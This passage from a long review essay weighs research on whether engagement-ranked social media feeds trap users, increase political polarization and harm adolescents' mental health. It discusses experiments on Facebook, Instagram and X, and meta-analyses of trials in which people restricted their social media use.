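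*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. The payment people demand to leave a platform depends on how they would fare if they left while everyone else stayed. If the platform makes life worse for non-users, for instance because they miss out on what their friends are doing, people will demand a high payment even if the platform benefits nobody.

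Suppose a student would be best off if Instagram didn't exist. Compared with that, she is $5 a month worse off when she and all her friends use it, and she would be $45 a month worse off if she were the only one not using it. (These amounts are invented.) She would demand $40 a month to quit by herself, and a conventional study would record this as a $40 benefit, even though she would pay $5 a month for everyone to quit.

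Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, the payment users would demand to leave, TikTok and Instagram benefited their users. Once the researchers accounted for the harm to non-users, the estimated benefit became negative. They also found that active users of a platform can prefer that it not exist. College students may be unusually sensitive to being left out, so the result might not hold for a retired person on Facebook. But it undermines the argument that people must be better off with these platforms because they would demand so much to leave.

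Some parents have tried to escape a similar trap together. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks them to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

A collective trap fits Winner's account well, because each person has good reason to stay but nobody chose the situation that makes leaving so hard. But ranking may not be what causes the trap. The experiments varied access to whole platforms, and students could feel just as excluded from an app with a chronological feed. Closing one platform for everyone might not free them either. Goodman and colleagues cite further work by Bursztyn and colleagues, which found that people value other social apps more if everyone loses TikTok than if they alone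 lose it. Some of the pressure to join would probably move to whichever app their friends chose next.

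## What have engagement-ranked feeds done to politics?

Researchers have tested the effect of ranking on politics more directly than its effect on attention. In several large experiments since 2020, they changed the posts in people's real feeds and then asked about their political views. Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and how they feel about the other. They usually used a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50 points.

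*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States for four decades, or roughly 24 points in all. Feeds are an obvious possible cause, but the experimental results seem to conflict. The experiments that academics ran with Meta in 2020 found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Newer experiments that researchers ran without the platforms' help did find effects, though mostly small ones.

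### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with a team of outside academics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the academics had the final say on the analysis and took no payment from Meta, which could not block any results. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to assess its rigour, praised the studies. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that he also said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

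Three of the experiments changed people's feeds from late September to late December. Guess and colleagues replaced engagement ranking with a chronological feed. On Facebook, this cut people's exposure to uncivil posts by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what people saw. But the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarization, views on issues, knowledge of the election or political participation.

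Another experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Iyer, these users saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, and may have learned less about current events. They were no less polarized than the comparison group.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the popular theory that people become more extreme in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from their own side. In the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users, they moved down everything posted by friends, pages and groups that the company estimated to share the user's political leaning. The average person with an unaltered feed saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average treated user saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent of the feed, and sources with no clear leaning filled most of the remaining space.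 Treated users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

None of the study's eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. A better explanation is that politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. For the median user, 6.9 per cent of posts were about politics, and 55 per cent of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who sees 267 posts a day would therefore get about ten political posts from their own side, and the experiment would have removed three or four of them.

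*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), from the same project, reports that removing political ads from tens of thousands of users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge.

Meta welcomed the findings. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. This is a fair summary of one autumn's experiments. But few critics claim that feeds act alone, and a three-month experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years.

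### The dispute over the emergency measures

The ranked feed in the chronological-feed study was not Facebook's normal one throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the published study did not report them. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in the period from 3 November 2020 to March 2021. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, recounts that they raised the problem in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study.

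This could greatly change the finding about untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported that its share was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had reduced the share by 24 per cent for the whole experiment, the share in the normal ranked feed would have been only about 22 per cent lower than in the chronological one. The drop began almost halfway through the experiment, so the right figure is probably between 22 and 40.9 per cent. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election rumours could have distorted their estimate, and that they and the original team defined untrustworthy sources differently.

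The original authors answer this kind of objection by saying that they never claimed to have tested every version of the algorithm. They acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Neil Malhotra, one of the authors, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. That limit is reasonable, but readers could not have known from the paper that the algorithm had changed partway through the study.

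The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less. People with chronological feeds saw a much larger share of untrustworthy content for three months, yet their attitudes did not differ measurably from those of other users. Without the emergency measures, the two groups would have seen more similar shares of untrustworthy content, so a difference in attitudes would have been less likely. The measures could have hidden an effect only if they also improved the ranked feed in some other way, such as by making it less hostile.

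Bagchi and colleagues also raise a problem that affects all research of this kind. Scientists registered their plans for the 2020 experiments in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve it while the study ran.

### Leaving the platforms altogether

If changing the feed has little effect, removing it completely might have more. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with those who stay. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran one with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They offered 27 per cent of the users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first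 week, so that both groups experienced deactivation.

In the American experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero on affective polarization, views on issues, trust in the election and turnout. People who left either platform took part in politics less, mainly online. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which describes a deactivation experiment during the French presidential election of 2022, also found that people who left Facebook lost some knowledge of the news.

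An earlier experiment, in 2018, found that leaving Facebook reduced an index of political polarization. The index combined several measures, including how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's view. Its measures of feelings towards the parties did not change significantly, so the two experiments' results are more similar than they seem.

Allcott and colleagues caution that their results apply only to people willing to deactivate their accounts for payment. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 53,000 agreed to take part and deactivate. The experiment also took individuals off Facebook while everyone around them kept using it. If Facebook had closed for everyone, news outlets and campaigns would have changed their behavior too.

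### Switching X's ranking on and off

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who were already used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching ranking on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the two feeds, and 24 per cent of the study's participants were already using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This switched ranking on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had.

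| Share of users who | Chronological before, kept it | Chronological before, switched to ranked | Ranked before, kept it | Ranked before, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| do not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

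Switching ranking on moved people's opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. This effect is small by the usual standards, but on some questions five to seven more people in every hundred gave the conservative answer. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties (affective polarization).

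Gauthier and colleagues trace the shift partly to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organizations. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while the liberal share differed less, at 32 and 33 per cent. People who had ranking switched on began to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained more posts by conservative accounts. Someone who later turned ranking off would still follow those accounts and would keep seeing much of what the ranking had introduced.

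This is a plausible reason why switching ranking off did nothing, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Nobody had ranking switched on and then off again. Those who had it switched off were a separate group who had already used the ranked feed for an unknown length of time. The people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such traits, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The result for switching ranking on is based on about 1,200 people, and it seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

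Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. The shift to the right therefore may not reflect the wishes of Elon Musk, who bought the company in autumn 2022.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes almost everything about what people see, so its effects may partly cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had some politics in their feeds. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party,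 support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of participants' feeds. After three days without changes, the extension moved them far down some people's feeds for a week, so they saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from the participant's own side, which increased exposure by 23 per cent.

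People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The study was published in *Science* in 2025.

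People with fewer hostile posts in their feeds liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, against 4.96 per cent in the comparison group. When hostile posts were added, the rate was 5.46 per cent, against 4.48 per cent without them. In both cases people liked a larger share of posts when they saw more hostile ones, as a company worried about engagement would expect, but neither difference was statistically significant.

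The experiment shows that hostile posts cool people's feelings towards the other party. Engagement ranking's part in this depends on how many such posts it adds. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking raised the hostile share of political tweets from 38 to 46 per cent, so it accounted for about a sixth of the hostile tweets. If the effect is proportional, removing that sixth would warm feelings by only about 0.4 degrees. But ranking also increased the hostile share by about a fifth, which is close to the increase that cooled feelings by 2.48 degrees in the experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined hostility differently, but it suggests that Twitter's ranking cooled feelings by somewhere between a negligible amount and about two degrees.

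### Five other ways to rank

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge invited researchers to propose better ranking systems, and a panel of experts helped choose which to test. Stray and colleagues tested three of the proposals and two rankings of their own on 9,386 people. A browser extension applied the same ranking to a person's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election.

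Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth recommended posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, such as ones showing a liberal group taking a typically conservative position. The last added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

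Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The index combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, because they felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The estimated effects of all five rankings were reductions in the index, but only two were statistically significant individually. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 SD, and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042 SD.

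| Outcome, all five rankings together | Change from the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization index | −0.027 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Reports of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |

The increase on X is surprising, because X presumably tunes its ranking to keep people on the site. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that nobody knows why it happened. The title slightly overstates the result, since time on the other two platforms fell. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The experiment found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, wellbeing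 or knowledge of the news.

These results are better evidence about remedies for polarization than about its causes. Adding news reduced polarization relative to the platforms' normal ranking, but that doesn't mean the normal ranking had increased it, since a chronological feed would have lacked the added news too. To show that engagement ranking increases affective polarization, an experiment would have to compare it with a feed that has no such ranking. The two large experiments that did this, on Meta's platforms and on X, found no effect on affective polarization.

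### What two degrees amount to

The table gives the main results on the 100-point scale. The figure for the Meta experiments is converted from standard deviations (SD). Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts their effects at less than 0.03 SD and the growth of American polarization over 40 years at 1.1 SD. If that growth was 24 points, one SD is about 22 points and 0.03 SD is about 0.7 points. The table also includes an experiment by Levy (2021) that asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. Stray and colleagues use it as a comparison.

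| Experiment | What changed | Thermometer result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's three feed experiments | chronological order, no reshares, fewer like-minded posts | less than about 0.7 points |
| Levy | news from the other side | gap smaller by 0.96 points |
| Stray and colleagues | five alternative rankings | gap smaller by 1.5 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | fewer hostile posts | other party 2.11 degrees warmer |
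| Piccardi and colleagues | more hostile posts | other party 2.48 degrees colder |

Researchers often translate such numbers into years of the national trend. Piccardi and colleagues equate a week with fewer hostile posts to reversing about three years of growing animosity, and Stray and colleagues equate their result to about two and a half years. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the effects sound more impressive than they are. If people rate the other party at 25 degrees on average, a rise of two degrees brings them to 27, which is still cold. The average also doesn't show whether everyone warmed slightly or one person in ten warmed by 20 degrees.

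It is also unclear how long the warmth lasts, because the final survey in the hostile-posts experiment took place the day after the changes ended. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello praises the study but notes that neither the duration of the effects nor their influence on voting is clear. Other attempts to reduce polarization, such as showing people a video or having them talk to an opponent, shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, but the effects tend to fade. A platform, however, could leave a new ranking in place indefinitely, so even a small effect might persist.

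### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. Facebook users already had a ranked feed before the 2020 experiments, so the researchers could only switch ranking off. When Gauthier and colleagues switched it off on X, they also found no change in opinions. The two studies would conflict only if switching ranking off had to undo any effects of switching it on.

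The effect also depends on what the researchers changed. Reducing like-minded posts on Facebook barely changed how much hostility people saw, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. The hostile-posts experiment on X removed almost ten percentage points of the feed, all of it posts chosen because they seemed likely to polarize. The two studies define hostile content differently, but the difference in how much they removed is large. Walter Quattrociocchi, another researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, similarly says that changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

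The platforms also differ. About a third of the posts that participants saw in the hostile-posts experiment were about politics or social issues, compared with about 7 per cent for the median Facebook user in 2020. Cunningham adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced the circulation of partisan material by then. An experiment on Facebook in 2018, when the company had just given comments and reshares their largest weights, might have had a different result.

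The length of the experiments is a less convincing explanation. The largest effect on feelings towards the other party came from a one-week experiment, and the six-month one found less. Longer experiments would be expected to have larger effects, since political attitudes, as Malhotra points out, are slow to change. The one-week result may be larger partly because that experiment had only a few hundred people in each group and was unlikely to detect an effect much smaller than two degrees. Its margin of error for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Small studies that find a significant result are more likely to overestimate the effect than to underestimate it, so the larger experiments are probably a better guide to its size.

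### Effects on everyone at once

Like A/B tests, these experiments can't detect a change that affects all users equally. Suppose politicians have learned from engagement ranking to attack each other, and their attacks have cooled everyone's feelings towards the other party by five degrees. Suppose also that using a ranked feed cools a person's feelings by one more degree. (Both numbers are invented.) An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed would detect only the one-degree effect.

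Some evidence suggests that ranking changes what people post. Party staff in Poland and Spain told Facebook's researchers that the 2018 ranking change rewarded attacks. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people wrote less toxic posts when toxic posts were hidden from them. People in the chronological-feed experiment still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, and ranking may have affected what those friends wrote. Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall more if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everyone, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment did not measure it.

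Cunningham, an economist who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, has tried to estimate how much the 2020 experiments missed. The experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 per cent for a month and a half before the survey, while the participant's friends and family carried on as usual. Allowing for such limits, he thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would detect. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between a quarter and just over half of the American rise. He also says the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise, though on these figures that would require an even larger multiplier.

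Cunningham acknowledges that these multipliers are rough judgments, and they show only that a large effect is possible. He doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because of evidence from outside the experiments.

### Four decades of polarization

American polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a great deal of partisan material, and both would have existed even if Facebook had never ranked posts.

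Other countries provide a further test because their citizens use many of the same platforms. Boxell and colleagues (2022) compared a dozen countries from 1978 to 2020 and found that affective polarization rose in some and fell in others. If engagement-ranked feeds were enough to increase affective polarization wherever people used them, it should have risen nearly everywhere.

This evidence has weaknesses too. Facebook introduced its first ranking algorithm in 2009, so most of the 42 years in the comparison came before ranked feeds. The data on groups that rarely used the internet end in 2012, before feeds reached their present size. Older people who never open Facebook may also hear about quarrels on it from television. And in countries where polarization fell, it might have fallen faster without ranked feeds.

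Even so, the long-run evidence makes it unlikely that feeds are the main cause of American polarization, and it rules out a uniform effect across countries. Feeds could have worsened polarization in countries with two hostile parties and partisan television, while doing little in countries with many parties that have to govern together. Nearly all the feed experiments took place in the United States, most of them around a presidential election, so they can't show whether the same ranking has different effects elsewhere.

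## Have engagement-ranked feeds harmed adolescents?

The charge that feeds have harmed adolescents combines three claims: that young people have become more distressed, that social media has contributed to this, and that engagement ranking, rather than online contact in general, has caused some of the harm. Most of the research concerns the second claim, and very little tests the third.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch have made the best-known case for harm. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use of today's platforms puts adolescents at substantially higher risk. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries. The answers could differ, because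 a platform could harm many teenagers even while the average teenager is getting happier, and average happiness could fall for reasons unrelated to phones.

Haidt and Rausch conclude that the platforms are unsafe and probably contributed to the trend. They describe their chapter as the case for the prosecution and ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial. They argue that making children wait for an account would do little harm if they are wrong, while leaving a dangerous product in place could do a great deal. Comparing these harms is a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it doesn't make the causal claims any more likely to be true.

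### Where young people have become unhappier

Haidt and Rausch draw on PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

The decline looks much less widespread over a longer period and a wider range of ages. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compare recent years with 2006–2010. In eight of ten world regions, containing about 90 per cent of the world's people, people under 25 now rate their lives more highly than they did then, or their ratings have at least risen relative to those of people over 25. Their ratings have fallen on both measures only in Western Europe and in the group of the United States, Canada, Australia and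 New Zealand. Those four countries rank between 122nd and 133rd of 136 for the change in happiness among people under 25.

The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because one covers 15-year-olds over three years and the other covers a broader group over more than fifteen years. But the second set is evidence against the view that social media alone is enough to make a generation unhappy, because young people use it about as much in Latin America, where youth wellbeing is high. Helliwell and colleagues find that heavy use is more strongly associated with lower wellbeing in English-speaking countries and Western Europe than elsewhere, but that this difference doesn't explain the large falls in wellbeing there. They still consider heavy use an important part of the explanation in some countries.

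Changes in reporting also complicate the trend. Diagnoses and hospital admissions can rise because doctors screen more patients or record the same condition differently, and teenagers may have become more willing to describe themselves as depressed. Questions about life satisfaction avoid the first two problems because they don't involve doctors, but a greater willingness to report unhappiness could still affect the answers somewhat. The fall in life satisfaction is therefore good evidence of a real change in the affected countries, but it doesn't show how much clinical illness has increased.

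The timing of the decline in adolescent mental health fits smartphones better than ranking. Haidt and Rausch date it to around 2012, when teenagers began to carry social media everywhere. Facebook had introduced its first ordering algorithm by then, and YouTube had just switched to ranking by watch time, but Instagram's main feed stayed chronological until 2016, and TikTok came later. Ranking on Instagram therefore can't have started a decline that began in the early 2010s, though it might have prolonged it.

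### Small correlations and doubled risks

Much of the dispute over whether social media contributed concerns how to describe the same correlations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two of the leading sceptics, reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. They thought this too little to justify a change in policy. Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. The ratio was 2.65 among girls.

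The choice of outcome explains part of the difference. Haidt and Rausch discuss Jeff Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis of 226 studies, which found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and an overall measure of wellbeing. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) That measure combined depression and anxiety with other outcomes, such as social wellbeing. The correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety alone. Haidt and Rausch are right that an average across outcomes can hide harm to one of them. But if the overall figure is close to zero because other outcomes look better, those benefits count too.

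A correlation of 0.13 means that use accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation in depression, but heavy users can still have a much higher risk of depression than light users. If depression scores follow a normal distribution and 10 per cent of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression, about 14 per cent of teenagers whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average would be over the cut-off, compared with about 8 per cent of those whose use is 1 standard deviation below average. The heavy users would have nearly 1.8 times the risk of the light users.

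However, a 2024 meta-analysis of 46 studies by Christopher Ferguson and colleagues found no evidence of a clinically relevant link between time spent on social media and adolescents' mental health problems, according to a summary in Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*.

Other parts of teenagers' lives are more strongly associated with how they feel. Helliwell and colleagues compared the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from low to high belonging at school with the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. For girls in Britain and Ireland, the gain associated with belonging was four times as large, and across 47 countries it was six times as large. These are correlations too, and heavy use might itself weaken a child's ties to school. But they suggest that anyone with a limited budget for making teenagers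 happier would do well to consider schools as well as phones.

### Which came first

The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that the causation may run the other way. She reads studies that follow people over time as showing that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more often than their healthier peers, or in different ways. For example, someone who feels too low to go out might spend the evening on a phone.

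Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support her claim, and point to newer ones. In a sample of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy social media use predicted later increases in internalizing symptoms, which include depression and anxiety. In another large American dataset, increases in use predicted later increases in depression, but earlier internalizing disorders didn't predict later use. Haidt and Rausch accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

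The longitudinal evidence now weighs against the view that distress leads to social media use and not the reverse. *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (epocrates, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 153 studies that followed children and adolescents over time. The analysis linked higher use to depression, self-injurious thoughts and lower school achievement, among other problems. The associations were small to moderate, about as large as those for a poor diet or too little exercise, according to PsyPost's *Massive analysis of longitudinal data*.

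Following people over time shows the order of events but doesn't rule out other causes. If classmates start bullying a child in September, the child may spend more time online by December and be depressed by March, even if the time online did no harm. The links with depression were also strongest where children or their parents reported use or symptoms themselves, and low mood could affect both reports.

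### What happens when people cut back

Randomized trials can deal with that problem by asking some people to use social media less, and three meta-analyses of such trials have found benefits. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers wellbeing in general, and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) covers only depression. A more recent preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers several outcomes.

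| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Average benefit of restricting use |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.17 SD for wellbeing |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 0.25 SD for depressive symptoms |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 0.22 SD for depressive symptoms, 0.19 SD for anxiety |

The three analyses presumably share many of the same trials, so they aren't independent confirmations. Haidt and Rausch treat the analysis by Burnell and colleagues as some of the best evidence for their side, but Burnell and colleagues say that it gives "only weak support" for restricting use.

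Two other meta-analyses found no significant benefit from reducing social media use. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed very short breaks with longer ones and included some studies that didn't reduce social media use at all. When other researchers reanalysed his data, trials of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, perhaps because they missed their apps, and trials of more than a week made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Burnell and colleagues, however, found no consistent relationship between a trial's length and its effect. The other meta-analysis, described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, covered trials in which people gave up social media completely. It found no significant change in their everyday moods or satisfaction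 with life. Neither outcome is a measure of depression, so the result is compatible with a modest fall in depressive symptoms.

Participants in these trials, like those in the trial that blocked mobile internet, knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to improve.

Giving people a time limit also doesn't guarantee that they use an app less. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four experiments in which a limit of 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve young adults' mental health. In the first three, participants started out at nearly three hours a day, and only 10 per cent of those given a limit stayed under 30 minutes for even one week, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need*. In the fourth, two of 229 people met the target every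 day. Because so few participants kept to the limit, these results are weak evidence about what would happen if young people used social media less, though they are good evidence against advising them to set themselves a strict limit.

A more basic problem is that the debate is about adolescents, but every sample in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues consisted of college students or adults, with an average age of 23. Courthouse News' *Teen social media bans spread despite limited evidence* reports that a 2026 review of experiments also found little direct evidence that bans improve teenagers' wellbeing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, an outside expert complained that the review discounted the existing trials as support for bans because they included no minors, yet used the same evidence to question bans. That criticism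 seems fair, because trials on 23-year-olds can't show whether a measure for 14-year-olds would work.

### Trials with teenagers

The British government commissioned a pilot with teenagers in 2026. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes 309 interviews with young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents, followed by a month in which some families restricted the use of six apps, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat. One group was limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, another had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third removed the apps, and a control group changed nothing.

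Participants in all three restricted groups described better sleep, mood and concentration, and more time with their families. Accounts of better sleep were most consistent under the curfew, which families also found easiest to enforce. Removing the apps helped concentration most but also cut teenagers off from friends, since many made weekend plans in Snapchat groups. Some parents compared the first week to withdrawal.

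Savanta acknowledges that none of this shows cause and effect. The researchers considered families' preferences when forming the groups, some participants switched to a different restriction, and most of the evidence is self-reported. The pilot is even weaker evidence about ranking, because it left YouTube, which has a ranked feed, unrestricted and restricted Snapchat, which many participants used mainly for messages.

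A larger randomized trial in Bradford, in northern England, applies restrictions to whole school classes. This should reduce the isolation that Savanta's participants described, because each student's classmates would be under the same restrictions. Its results were not yet available in July 2026.

Restricting a whole class is also relevant to Haidt and Rausch's argument that ordinary trials understate the harm. They say that once nearly every teenager had moved online, even those without accounts had fewer friends to meet in person. A trial in which students quit individually, like the experiments on polarization, can't measure what would happen if everybody quit. The effect could therefore be larger than such trials find, but this limitation doesn't show that it is.

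### What a small average can hide

The trials' average effects are around 0.2 SD, and some estimates are smaller. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* recounts an argument by the research group HLI that an effect of 0.09 SD could do substantial harm across millions of users, even though many scholars would call it trivial.

People can disagree about this without either side making a mistake, because an effect that is small for each person can add many cases across a population. If depression scores are normally distributed and 10 per cent of people are above the cut-off, the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone's score then rises by 0.1 SD, the cut-off is only 1.18 SD above the new average, and about 11.9 per cent of people are over it. Hardly anyone would notice a change that small in themselves, but the number of people above the cut-off has risen by nearly a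 fifth. Haidt and Rausch estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media, so the same increase among them would be roughly 730,000 people.

Nobody knows whether the effect is spread that evenly. The next table keeps the average effect at 0.1 SD but varies how it is spread across people, assuming that those harmed started out no more or less depressed than others.

| Who changes | Share above the cut-off |
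|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% |
| Everyone gets worse by 0.1 SD | 11.9% |
| One in ten gets worse by 1 SD, the rest don't change | 12.9% |
| One in five gets worse by 1 SD, the rest improve by 0.125 SD | 14.2% |

In the last row, four out of five teenagers are better off with social media, but depression has increased more than in any other row. A trial that reported only the average couldn't distinguish the last row from the others. The rows also need different remedies, because in the last one it would be better to help the other one in five than to take the apps away from everybody, if someone could identify those teenagers.

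Haidt and Rausch make a similar calculation with a larger effect. They apply a benefit of 0.22 SD to a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. About 7.7 per cent of people would score below 41 before the change and 5 per cent after, so they conclude that two weeks of reduced use could plausibly cut depression among young adults by about a third. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a short-term average from volunteers would apply to everyone. The preprint's estimate, which also depends on such trials, is that a short-term worldwide reduction could plausibly prevent 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms.

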